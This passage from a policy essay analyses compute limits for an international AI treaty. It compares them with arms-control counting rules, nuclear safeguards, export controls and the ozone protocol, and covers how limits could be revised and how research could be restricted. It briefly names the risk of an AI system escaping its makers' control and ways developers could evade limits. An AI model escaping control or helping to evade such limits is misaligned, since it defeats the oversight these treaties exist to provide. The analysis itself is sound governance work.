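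The 2023 US executive order tried to deal with this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to Hooker, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six without clearly presenting more risk than earlier models. General models with some knowledge of biology, such as Galactica 120B, probably fell outside the definition because biological sequences did not make up most of their training data.

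A treaty could not enforce such a low threshold by counting chips. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s perform 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, and any university department could have that many. A drafter worried about these tools would do better to define them by purpose and regulate the data, the release of the model or the laboratory equipment needed to act on its output.

### Harmless models above the limit

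A model can use a lot of compute for reasons unrelated to danger. Hooker gives the example of multilingual models. When a model of a given size covers more languages, its performance in each tends to fall, so the developer needs more compute to compensate. A limit on training runs would therefore constrain a developer serving speakers of thirty languages more than one that works only in English. It would also disadvantage inefficient developers. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was among the few models trained with more than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI, but it did not clearly outperform the best competing models.

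The number of such cases will grow if training continues to expand. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶.

In the European Union, a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can present evidence that it poses no systemic risk, and if the European Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. This exemption would be difficult to copy in a treaty. Poor performance on a test is weak evidence that a model is harmless, so the other parties would have good reason to refuse most requests. Governments that sign a ban therefore have to accept that it will also block harmless models above the limit.

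### Three replies

Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that a compute threshold is a first filter that selects a few models for closer attention, after which tests determine which ones need restrictions. Other regulators use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks, although a large audience does not prove that a platform is harmful. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a "very crude" proxy but think it is still the best available for this purpose, because regulators can measure it cheaply and before training starts.

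This is a good answer to the problem of harmless models above the threshold when the duty is to report or test. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) likewise defends thresholds for registration duties, but calls for a careful cost-benefit analysis before governments restrict how developers may release a model.

The reply does not justify a ban. Heim and Koessler themselves argue that crude proxies should trigger only light, provisional requirements, and that more burdensome, definitive ones should depend on better measures. They allow an exception if the threshold is so high that it affects only a few wealthy companies. That exception could cover a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, perhaps 10²⁶, but hardly 10²⁴.

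A filter also does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, because it lets them through without closer examination. In response to this half of Hooker's objection, Heim and Koessler mainly suggest other laws that do not depend on compute.

Another reply is that inference also needs chips, so a limit on chips restricts it even if a limit on training runs does not. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) reports that inference accounted for 60% of Google's machine learning energy use between 2019 and 2021. However, a chip limit restricts mass use much more effectively than it restricts a few important tasks.

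A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. With 10,000 times as much inference compute, each answer would take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 83 minutes on one H100 at 40% utilisation. If 100 million people each asked for ten such answers a day, the developer would need about 58 million H100s, nearly three times as many as all the AI chips Epoch AI has counted. But 16 H100s, the largest group that MIRI's draft would leave undeclared, could produce about 280 answers a day. Even at a quarter of that speed, they could produce 70, which may be enough for someone trying to break into one protected network.

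Inspectors would have trouble policing inference directly. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor or control it. Some commercial technology already exists for most of them, but Ansari judged none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

Ord suggests keeping the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for models in general and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training allows them to benefit from a lot of inference. This targets the right models, and inspectors could check training records for the reinforcement learning. But almost every leading developer now trains models to reason, so the real limit would be 10²⁴, with all the difficulties of enforcing a limit that low. If the parties use two thresholds, the lower one should also apply when someone adds reasoning training to a finished model. Otherwise a developer could train a model without it, using 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and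 leave the reasoning training to a partner.

### What the limit is meant to prevent

How much these errors matter depends on the aim of the agreement. If governments mainly fear the misuse of narrow tools, Hooker's objection is close to decisive, because such tools can require little compute, small groups can build them, and other abilities spread from stronger models through distillation. The objection is just as strong for familiar harms such as toxic text and leaks of private data, which Hooker notes get worse with scale but already appear far below 10²⁵ FLOP.

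The objection is weaker if the aim is to prevent anyone from building a first system well beyond today's best. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argued that new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. GPT-5 shows this is not always so. But a developer trying to go far beyond the frontier has no stronger model to distil from, and will want to combine every source of capability, including a large training run. Heim and Koessler expected that post-training could not make up for several generations of growth in compute, partly because some techniques work better on larger models.

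They wrote that just before reasoning models appeared, so a drafter should allow for larger surprises than they did. Suppose the parties believe that the first dangerous system would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, with current post-training and ordinary amounts of inference. Another advance in post-training like the one behind GPT-5 would cut that to 10²⁷. Using a thousand times more inference would cut it by a further factor of 126 under Ord's rule, to about 8 × 10²⁴, at least for tasks that benefit from long reasoning. A training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would stop a developer who relied on the post-training advance alone, but not one who combined it with the extra inference.

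However, the system that got through would be very expensive to use. If each task took a thousand times more inference, the same chips could run only a thousandth as many copies. Ord points out that the first AI systems to match human workers might then cost more than the workers, and that governments and safety researchers could study these systems before they had large effects. A training limit that failed this way could still leave some time to respond, especially if the parties also limited chips.

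## How countable limits fared in earlier agreements and controls

Governments have relied on imperfect proxies before. American and Soviet negotiators counted missile launchers because they could not count warheads. Nuclear inspectors weigh plutonium and uranium to check whether a state could be building a bomb. American export officials limited the speed of computers rival states could buy, hoping to slow their weapons programmes. Each proxy was much easier to measure than the danger it stood for, and critics complained that each was the wrong thing to measure.

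### Missile launchers and warheads

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, counting silos on land and launch tubes in submarines as launchers.

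Satellites could count launchers but not warheads, which sat on top of missiles inside closed silos. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a short history of the talks, intensive research had gone into ways of verifying an agreement without entering the other side's territory. The interim agreement, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), relies on "national technical means of verification", which mainly meant satellites. It barred each party from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding launchers from them.

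The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists limits of 1,054 missile silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The United States could have up to 710 submarine missile tubes and the Soviet Union 950, but any tubes beyond the existing 656 and 740 had to replace older launchers. The Soviet Union therefore kept several hundred more launchers than the United States.

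Washington accepted this partly because it was ahead in weapons, which the agreement did not count. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, points out that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers anyway. It also warns that the growing Soviet lead in launchers might soon have threatened the American "advantage in weapons".

That advantage came from MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The Interim Agreement expressly allowed both sides to modernise their missiles. If the United States replaced a single-warhead missile with a Minuteman III, the silo held three warheads and still counted as one launcher.

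The negotiators knew about this gap. In an interpretation of the ABM Treaty that they initialled the same day, they ruled out defensive interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead, but they set no such rule for offensive missiles.

The two sides also left smaller gaps in the agreement. The United States wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused, and the United States could only declare that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The agreement forbade converting silos for light missiles into silos for modern heavy ones, but the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. They limited increases in silo dimensions to 10% to 15% without saying whether this applied to one dimension or all. A silo that grows by 15% in diameter alone gains 32% in volume, and one that also grows by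 15% in depth gains 52%.

### Counting warheads by missile type

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed at Vladivostok to set a separate limit on missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be MIRVed (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The two governments did not sign SALT II until June 1979 (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, Federation of American Scientists, 1979).

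Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so SALT II assigned warheads by type. If a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. So did every launcher of a type built and tested for such missiles, even if it held a single-warhead missile. The treaty counted all silos in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRVed.

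This rule deliberately overcounts. A country that wanted to exclude some of its launchers from the count had to make them look different from the outside. The Soviet Union, for instance, promised to alter 31 aerial tankers within six months so that observers could tell them apart from bombers of the same model.

SALT II also froze the number of warheads per missile at the highest number each side had already tested.

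| Missile type | Country | Most warheads in a flight test |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | 7 |
| Poseidon C-3 | United States | 14 |
| Trident C-4 | United States | 7 |
| RS-16 | Soviet Union | 4 |
| RS-18 | Soviet Union | 6 |
| RS-20 | Soviet Union | 10 |
| RSM-50 | Soviet Union | 7 |

The Minuteman III shows the weakness of counting warheads by tests. It had been tested with more than three warheads, but the United States had never deployed it with more than three and separately promised to keep it at that number. The drafters also expected evasion during testing. A missile carrying only six warheads could be used to practise releasing ten, so the treaty limited release manoeuvres as well as warheads.

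Even with these rules, SALT II permitted a very high total. It allowed 1,200 MIRVed missiles and up to 14 warheads on each submarine missile, so a country that put all 1,200 on submarines could have had 16,800 warheads on them. The treaty never entered into force, though its counting rules reappeared in a stricter form.

START, which the two countries signed in 1991, finally limited warheads directly. The US State Department's *START Treaty* gives ceilings of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 of those warheads on ballistic missiles. Warheads were still "attributed", with each existing missile type assigned an agreed number and each new type assigned the highest number tested.

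A country could have tried to lower its warhead count by testing a large new missile with a single warhead. START therefore set a minimum count for many new types, according to the treaty text published by the human rights organisation Equipo Nizkor. The count had to be at least 40% of the missile's throw-weight (roughly, the weight it can deliver) divided by the weight of its lightest tested warhead, rounded down. A missile that could deliver 12 times the weight of its lightest warhead would count as at least four warheads, because 40% of 12 is 4.8. START also let inspectors check at bases, which SALT had been designed to avoid.

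A limit on training compute has much the same weakness as the launcher freeze, because better methods add capability without adding FLOP, as MIRVs added warheads without adding launchers. The party with better methods also has a reason to prefer a limit that ignores them, as the United States had in 1972. The United States may be in that position again if its laboratories keep their best techniques secret.

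Rules for hardware could follow the START minimum. Inspectors could count every chip of a given type at the fastest speed anyone has achieved with that type, in whichever number format is fastest, unless the owner can prove a chip ran more slowly. This would overstate the speed of some honest users' chips, but they could avoid that by keeping good records.

Counting by type works less well for AI models than for missiles, because missiles of one type are nearly identical, while two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a lot in ability. Missiles also fly hundreds or thousands of kilometres through open sky during tests, where the other side can watch them, whereas a developer can test a new training method inside an ordinary data centre without anyone outside noticing.

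The gap in the launcher count also had a physical limit, because a missile can lift only so much weight. By 1979, the most warheads either country had tested on a single missile was 14. If efficiency tripled each year, a compute limit would be 14 times looser after about two years and five months, and nobody knows of a similar ceiling on efficiency gains.

### Significant quantities of nuclear material

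The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not secretly taking material for weapons. It organises this work around the *significant quantity*, which it defines as the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during processing. The significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

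Critics have long called these figures too high. Cochran and Paine (1995) argued in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* that skilled designers need much less. They worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. In another paper, Cochran complained that "considerable misinformation" remained about how little material a weapon requires, even after almost half a century of nuclear weapons.

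The usual reply is that a significant quantity is a goal for inspection, not an estimate of the smallest possible weapon. The IAEA uses it to decide how often to visit a plant and how precisely to measure the material there. This reply describes the purpose fairly but does not fully answer the critics, who argue that less than 8 kg may be enough for a weapon. Inspectors who plan their work to detect a loss of 8 kg are more likely to miss a smaller one.

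A lower figure would also be harder to verify. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 0.1%. The uncertainty is 8 kg, or one significant quantity, so enough plutonium for a weapon could be missing without the plant's accounts showing it. Halving the figure would require measurements twice as precise, or cameras and seals to compensate for the imprecision. AI auditors have the same problem with large developers, because an error of a few per cent covers more chips every year.

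Drafters can borrow the distinction between an inspection goal and a danger line. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s for undeclared groups of chips is in effect a significant quantity. It sets the amount that inspectors should try not to lose track of, without implying that 17 chips would be dangerous. The parties should say openly which kind of number they are agreeing on, because a government that mistakes an inspection goal for a danger line may assume that everything below it is harmless.

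The comparison fails over time because the physics of plutonium does not change, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The IAEA has kept its figures for decades, and critics say they were too high from the start, not that they went out of date. If 16 chips are the right number today, an efficiency gain of 3× a year would make it about five chips next year and two the year after.

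A state that diverts eight kilograms of plutonium has to divert more to build further weapons, but a developer that succeeds in one secret training run can run copies of the model on as many chips as it can find. An AI inspectorate therefore has more reason than the IAEA to set its detection goal well below the estimated danger line.

### Speed limits on exported computers

The third precedent, American export controls on computers, used a measure of computation itself. During the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer to countries such as Russia and China if its speed exceeded a set number of millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The controls were meant to keep the fastest machines away from people designing weapons or breaking codes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, called the General Accounting Office until 2004), which audits the executive branch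 for Congress, reviewed these controls several times.

| Date | Licence needed above | Ordinary machines that officials expected |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 1,500 MTOPS | – |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian users | Up to 7,000 MTOPS, widely available by 1997 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Eight-processor computers with 26,000 MTOPS, in early 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS (previously 85,000) | 32-processor servers with about 190,000 MTOPS, in early 2002 |
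| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | Computers already available worldwide |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions to the export limit on computer speed since 1993, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold in eight years, or about 2.4× a year on average. The peak speed of one H100 is about 5,000 times the 2002 limit, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

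Officials set each limit by looking at what ordinary buyers could soon get. Defense Department staff told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS limit was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on military uses. GAO found that computers at or below that level could do 98% of the department's military computing. A 2001 report by the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had concluded that machines with at least 10,000 MTOPS, one-nineteenth of the new limit, would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers.

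The law required the President to explain to Congress how rival states might use the newly permitted computers and how that would affect national security, but presidents mostly didn't. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) notes that the August 2000 justification covered 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran at or below the new limit. According to GAO's second *Export Controls* report of 1998, the executive branch had not worked out which performance levels mattered to specific countries, except for nuclear weapons. EU and California legislators later chose their compute thresholds in a similar way, by looking at which companies were building large models.

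### Was the technology really beyond control?

The government's main defence was that restricting something anyone could buy would be pointless. The 1996 revision relied on a Stanford University study that described computers with 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS as already uncontrollable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for this in the study. Most foreign suppliers belonged to American companies or came from countries with similar controls, and GAO concluded that buyers in countries like China could not easily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without facing restrictions.

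The same thing happened in 2002, when the White House named ten companies that would soon sell the 32-processor servers, based on what the industry had told it. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making them. Demand for such machines in the countries concerned was also small. The government received only 16 licence applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved all but one.

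Buyers could get around the limits on individual computers by connecting many slower, unrestricted ones into a cluster. By early 2000, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the President announced that August. GAO called the controls on individual machines "ineffective" for this reason. Two years later, the State Department cited clusters to justify raising the limit, and GAO responded by citing a Defense Department analysis that showed a cluster could not do everything a single powerful computer could. Experts at American nuclear laboratories had also said that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

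MTOPS had also become a poor measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly data moved from memory or between processors. Officials, companies and academics who met in 1997 found that the performance of delivered computers differed from the calculated figure by a factor of two. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with "Adjusted Peak Performance", measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second), which gives more weight to specialised scientific machines.

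The new formula was easier to calculate, but it did not settle where to set the limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported that 28 of the 29 computers licensed since the previous change would no longer have needed a licence. The Defense Department replied that many of them were already obsolete, since such machines last three to six years, and that analysing every military use was impractical. It thought controls could keep only the most efficient and reliable machines from rivals. GAO objected that computers the United States considers obsolete may still be useful to a country with nothing better.

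Checks on exported computers were also weak. An American official could visit a buyer and confirm that the computer was there, but could not check what it was doing. In China, the government decided when these visits happened, and more than 700 had yet to take place in January 2002.

Much of this applies directly to AI. Distributed training undermines a limit on cluster size, just as clusters undermined a limit on single machines. Drafters who rely on companies for forecasts should expect them to describe new hardware as unstoppable. A chip inventory misses the same things those visits missed.

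A treaty limit on training runs would differ from the export controls in two helpful ways. First, it would still forbid a run split among several machines. Second, the United States and China would both have agreed to it, and neither could loosen it without the other's consent. China never agreed to the export controls and had little reason to help enforce them, and the United States could change its limit alone. It did so in 2002, while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates such controls, stayed at 28,000 MTOPS.

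As ordinary computers became faster, officials raised the export limit to avoid restricting office equipment. Under an AI treaty, by contrast, better training methods would be a reason to lower the limit. But as hardware prices fell, more companies would reach the limit each year and ask for it to be raised.

### A general ban with lists underneath

The main rule of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, depends on the purpose for which a chemical is held rather than on a list or fixed quantity. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose.

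The convention supplements this general ban with three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which are used to guide inspections. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. For Schedule 2, plants must declare their activities above a threshold that ranges from 1 kg to one tonne a year, depending on the chemical. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, which plants must declare above 30 tonnes a year and which make a plant open to inspection above 200 tonnes. Exceeding a Schedule 2 or 3 threshold does not itself violate the convention, and the general ban still applies to quantities below it.

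The general ban matters when someone invents a weapon that is not in the schedules. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used an unscheduled nerve agent from the Novichok family. The ban still applied because the agent met the convention's definition of a chemical weapon. The parties added these agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

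A treaty with only a FLOP limit would not restrict models by their purpose. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be legal under a limit of 10²⁶ even if its makers had built it to attack power grids. The convention's test of whether quantities fit their stated purpose also suits chips fairly well. Under such a test, an insurer that said it needed 50,000 H100s to process claims would have to justify that number, whatever the limit on training runs.

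The comparison with nerve agents is weaker for AI that people would use for many things. Nerve agents have no everyday commercial use, but the same general-purpose model may write code for a hospital and for a criminal. A ban by purpose also helps little if the danger comes from a system that escapes its makers' control, because they never intended the harm. For that risk, the parties need a rule that applies regardless of intent, and a limit on inputs is one of the few candidates.

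### The pace of revision

None of these earlier limits faced change as fast as AI's for long. Seven years passed between the launcher freeze and the signing of a treaty with rules for MIRVs. If an unrevised compute limit became three times looser each year, it would be about 2,200 times looser after seven years, and about 12 times looser after the 27 months it took to update the chemical schedules.

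The export controls are the closest match. They were revised every 14 months on average, and AI methods would improve by a factor of about 3.5 in that time. But each revision allowed exporters to sell more, and few of them objected. An AI treaty would need to tighten its limits at least as often, and each change would forbid previously legal training runs.

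## Revising the limit and restricting research

As research makes a numerical limit outdated, the parties to an AI agreement can change the number or slow the research. Earlier treaties offer procedures for changing a number. Slowing research is a much bigger step, because governments would have to restrict what people may study and publish.

### Up or down?

A law meant to cover only the leading developers needs a higher threshold as they train larger models, while a treaty meant to keep a capability out of reach needs a lower limit as methods improve. Suppose both start at 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest training runs grow 5× a year and g is 3. After three years, the law's threshold should be 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the treaty's limit 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold is then more than 3,000 times the limit, so treaty drafters can't simply adopt a domestic threshold and its later updates.

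Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP when necessary, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP more capable, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it lets more companies exceed the threshold. The article is more naturally read as calling for a higher threshold, since the threshold should also reflect the state of the art.

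The Commission can make this change through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or within six if either asks for more time.

By mid-2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

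Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although dozens of models were expected to pass it within months. The next reform of the Act, the amending regulation of 27 July 2026, neither suspended nor delayed the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and the AI Act Service Desk's text from that month still gives the threshold as 10²⁵.

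The Commission had the legal power to act and the support of two large member states, but it has not changed the threshold, which dates from 2023. For a reporting duty, the delay mostly means extra paperwork. If a treaty limit were not lowered, it would allow more capable models every year. Lowering it would also have less support, because companies that welcome a higher reporting threshold would oppose a lower limit.

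### Who may change the number

Negotiating each change as a treaty amendment would take too long. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, have never amended it and review it only every five years. At g = 3, a compute limit becomes 243 times looser in five years. The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has a review conference every three years, but the limit would still become 27 times looser between conferences.

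Scher and colleagues would therefore leave most changes to a technical body. Its director-general could change the training limits or the 16-chip rule immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and each would have a veto.

Thirty days is a reasonable delay, since a limit loosens by only about 9% in that time at g = 3. The veto is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. That holds for proposals to raise the limit, but better methods loosen a limit without any vote. If the director-general cuts the limit to compensate, either power can bring back the old number a month later by withholding its agreement. Either power could also refuse the director-general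 a second term, which might discourage unwelcome cuts.

The body would also need a way to choose the new limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that meets regularly and uses a broad set of capability tests. When a model matches the previous best performance with less compute, the panel would lower the limit. They would add a substantial safety margin because tests are imprecise, but they don't specify which tests to use.

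### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows how states can accept binding changes without ratifying each one. Countries can change how much of a listed chemical they may produce or consume, and when, through an adjustment, which does not need ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

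Article 2(9) sets out the procedure for adjustments:

1. The secretariat sends a proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

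The parties soon used this procedure to tighten the limits. The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding hydrofluorocarbons, by contrast, required an amendment, which the parties adopted in 2016 and the United States ratified only in 2022.

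An AI treaty could divide its rules in the same way. Changing the FLOP limit or the size allowed for undeclared chip groups would be an adjustment, while adding a new kind of restriction, for instance on inference, would need an amendment. National laws would have to follow automatically. The United States did this for ozone in 1990, when Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the domestic phase-out if the parties agreed on a faster one.

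The procedure takes at least a year from proposal to effect, unless the parties choose an earlier date. At g = 3, the limit loosens threefold in that year, so the parties should choose a number that suits the date it takes effect.

The voting rule would be harder to copy. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI, and if both must agree, either can again block a cut by doing nothing. An agreement could instead let either country lower the limit alone, by up to a factor agreed in advance, but require both to agree to raise it. This would give the more cautious government the final say, though a country with few chips might also use it to hold back a rival with many.

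The ozone negotiators also had an advantage that AI negotiators lack. Chemical companies had developed replacements for CFCs and could profit from a faster phase-out, but AI developers have no substitute to sell in place of larger models.

### A limit that falls every year

The parties can avoid many of these arguments by writing the cuts into the treaty, so that the limit keeps falling even if they disagree. The table shows a limit that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and falls to a third of its previous value each year, which assumes that g is 3. If g is 3, the best legal model stays as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP at signing. The last column shows how much compute it would have taken at signing to train a model as capable as the best legal one if g is actually 6. The other columns use MIRI's estimates of costs and chip speeds.

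| Years after signing | Limit in FLOP | Rough cost of the largest legal run | Time for 16 H100s to reach the limit | Equivalent at signing if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | $10 million | 20 years | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $3.3 million | 6.7 years | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.1 million | 2.2 years | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | $370,000 | 9 months | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | $120,000 | 3 months | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
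| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | $41,000 | 1 month | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

If g is 6, the limit still loses half its real strength every year under the schedule, and after five years the best legal model matches one that would have taken 32 times the original limit. That gap is serious, but under a fixed limit the factor would have been 7,776, so a schedule based on a wrong estimate is still much better than none.

Correcting the mistake late would be painful. If the parties realised after three years that g was 6, they would have to cut the limit at once from 3.7 × 10²³ to 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, an eighth of what developers had planned for. They would then have to divide it by six each year.

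The schedule can also fall too fast. If g is only 1.5, the best legal new model after five years would only match one trained with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP at signing. Developers could not replace an old legal model with an equally good one, and nobody would be safer. A schedule also can't anticipate a sudden invention, so the technical body would still need its emergency power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at g = 3.

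If the limit fell threefold at the end of each year, developers would be tempted to start their largest runs in December. Monthly cuts of about 9% would lower the limit by the same amount over a year and remove most of this incentive. The treaty could also hold each run to the limit in force on the day it ends, which developers would know in advance.

As the middle columns show, lowering the limit on this schedule restricts developers with much smaller budgets and makes violations harder to detect. At signing, the limit affects only developers with about $10 million to spend on one run. By the fifth year, it affects a university department with $41,000, and 16 undeclared chips can exceed it in a month. After a little over six years, it reaches 10²² FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft does not monitor training. Lowering the limit can therefore gain several years, but if methods keep improving,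 violations will eventually be too small for inspectors to find.

### Progress waiting for chips

A falling limit also hides progress. The best legal models may stay equally capable from year to year while the methods behind them keep improving. Anyone who later gets permission for a large training run, or breaks the treaty, can then use all the improvements at once.

Lifland, in an argument about delaying training runs, calls this build-up a "software overhang". If companies postpone their runs but continue their research, AI may improve suddenly when the next run is approved. Meanwhile, China could steal the unused methods, or they could spread to others. Lifland therefore wants to slow the research too.

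In the burst after a two-year delay, the first new run would match one nine times as large before the delay, or 36 times as large if g is 6. The effect is greater if a treaty with a falling limit collapses. Suppose the treaty in the table ended after five years, with g at 3. A site with 100,000 H100s could then complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days, and other governments would have only that long to react. The result would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP at signing, about 2,400 times what the treaty had permitted until then.

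These figures assume that g stays the same under the treaty, which may be too pessimistic. If many methods help only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for older ones, researchers working under a low limit would find fewer improvements. Some of the stored methods might also fail when first tried at scale. A delay still gives safety researchers and governments time to prepare, even if the next step is larger. But the parties could not tell from legal models alone how much progress had accumulated, which makes ending the agreement more dangerous the longer it lasts.

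Lifland prefers a cap on research compute as the remedy, while MIRI would restrict which ideas researchers may pursue. A compute cap slows experiments without anyone having to decide which ideas are allowed, although auditors still have to distinguish research from other work.

### MIRI's restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. First, steady progress lowers the compute a dangerous model needs, until ordinary consumer computers are enough. They doubt anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try. Second, a single invention could cause a jump with little warning. Third, a different approach to AI might need far less computation than today's methods, so a compute limit would hardly restrain it.

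The draft covers four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across unmonitored sites or evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body would classify this research as "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would have to monitor controlled research and make it available to the division. They would have to stop prohibited research, which nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for particular tasks, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

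Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to its researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted subjects, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research. Whistleblowers and their families would get protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum, and companies could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but warn that this might look like bribing citizens to betray their country.

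They think this is feasible because few people can do the most important work. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and believe a few hundred of them are critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget. By contrast, the top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

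The approved list for monitored training runs would also help enforce the ban. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in a declared run would have evidence of forbidden research. But the list covers only methods that change a model's parameters. Better prompts, or software that lets a model work on a task for longer, would not appear in the training code.

Even a partly successful ban would make the compute limit last longer. If it lowered g from 3 to 1.5, the limit could fall from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP over 5.7 years instead of 2.1 without allowing more capable models.

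### Judging research

Input limits are attractive because inspectors can count chips without matching the leading laboratories' expertise. A research ban loses part of this advantage because somebody has to decide which ideas would make AI more capable.

The transformer shows how difficult that can be. Its inventors at Google presented it in 2017 mainly as a way to translate text, and tested it on English, German and French. Under MIRI's draft, an official would probably have treated translation as a specific use and let the work continue. To stop it, the official would have had to predict that nearly every leading AI system would soon use the same design. An official who blocked anything with possible wider uses would also have blocked much harmless work on translation, speech and images.

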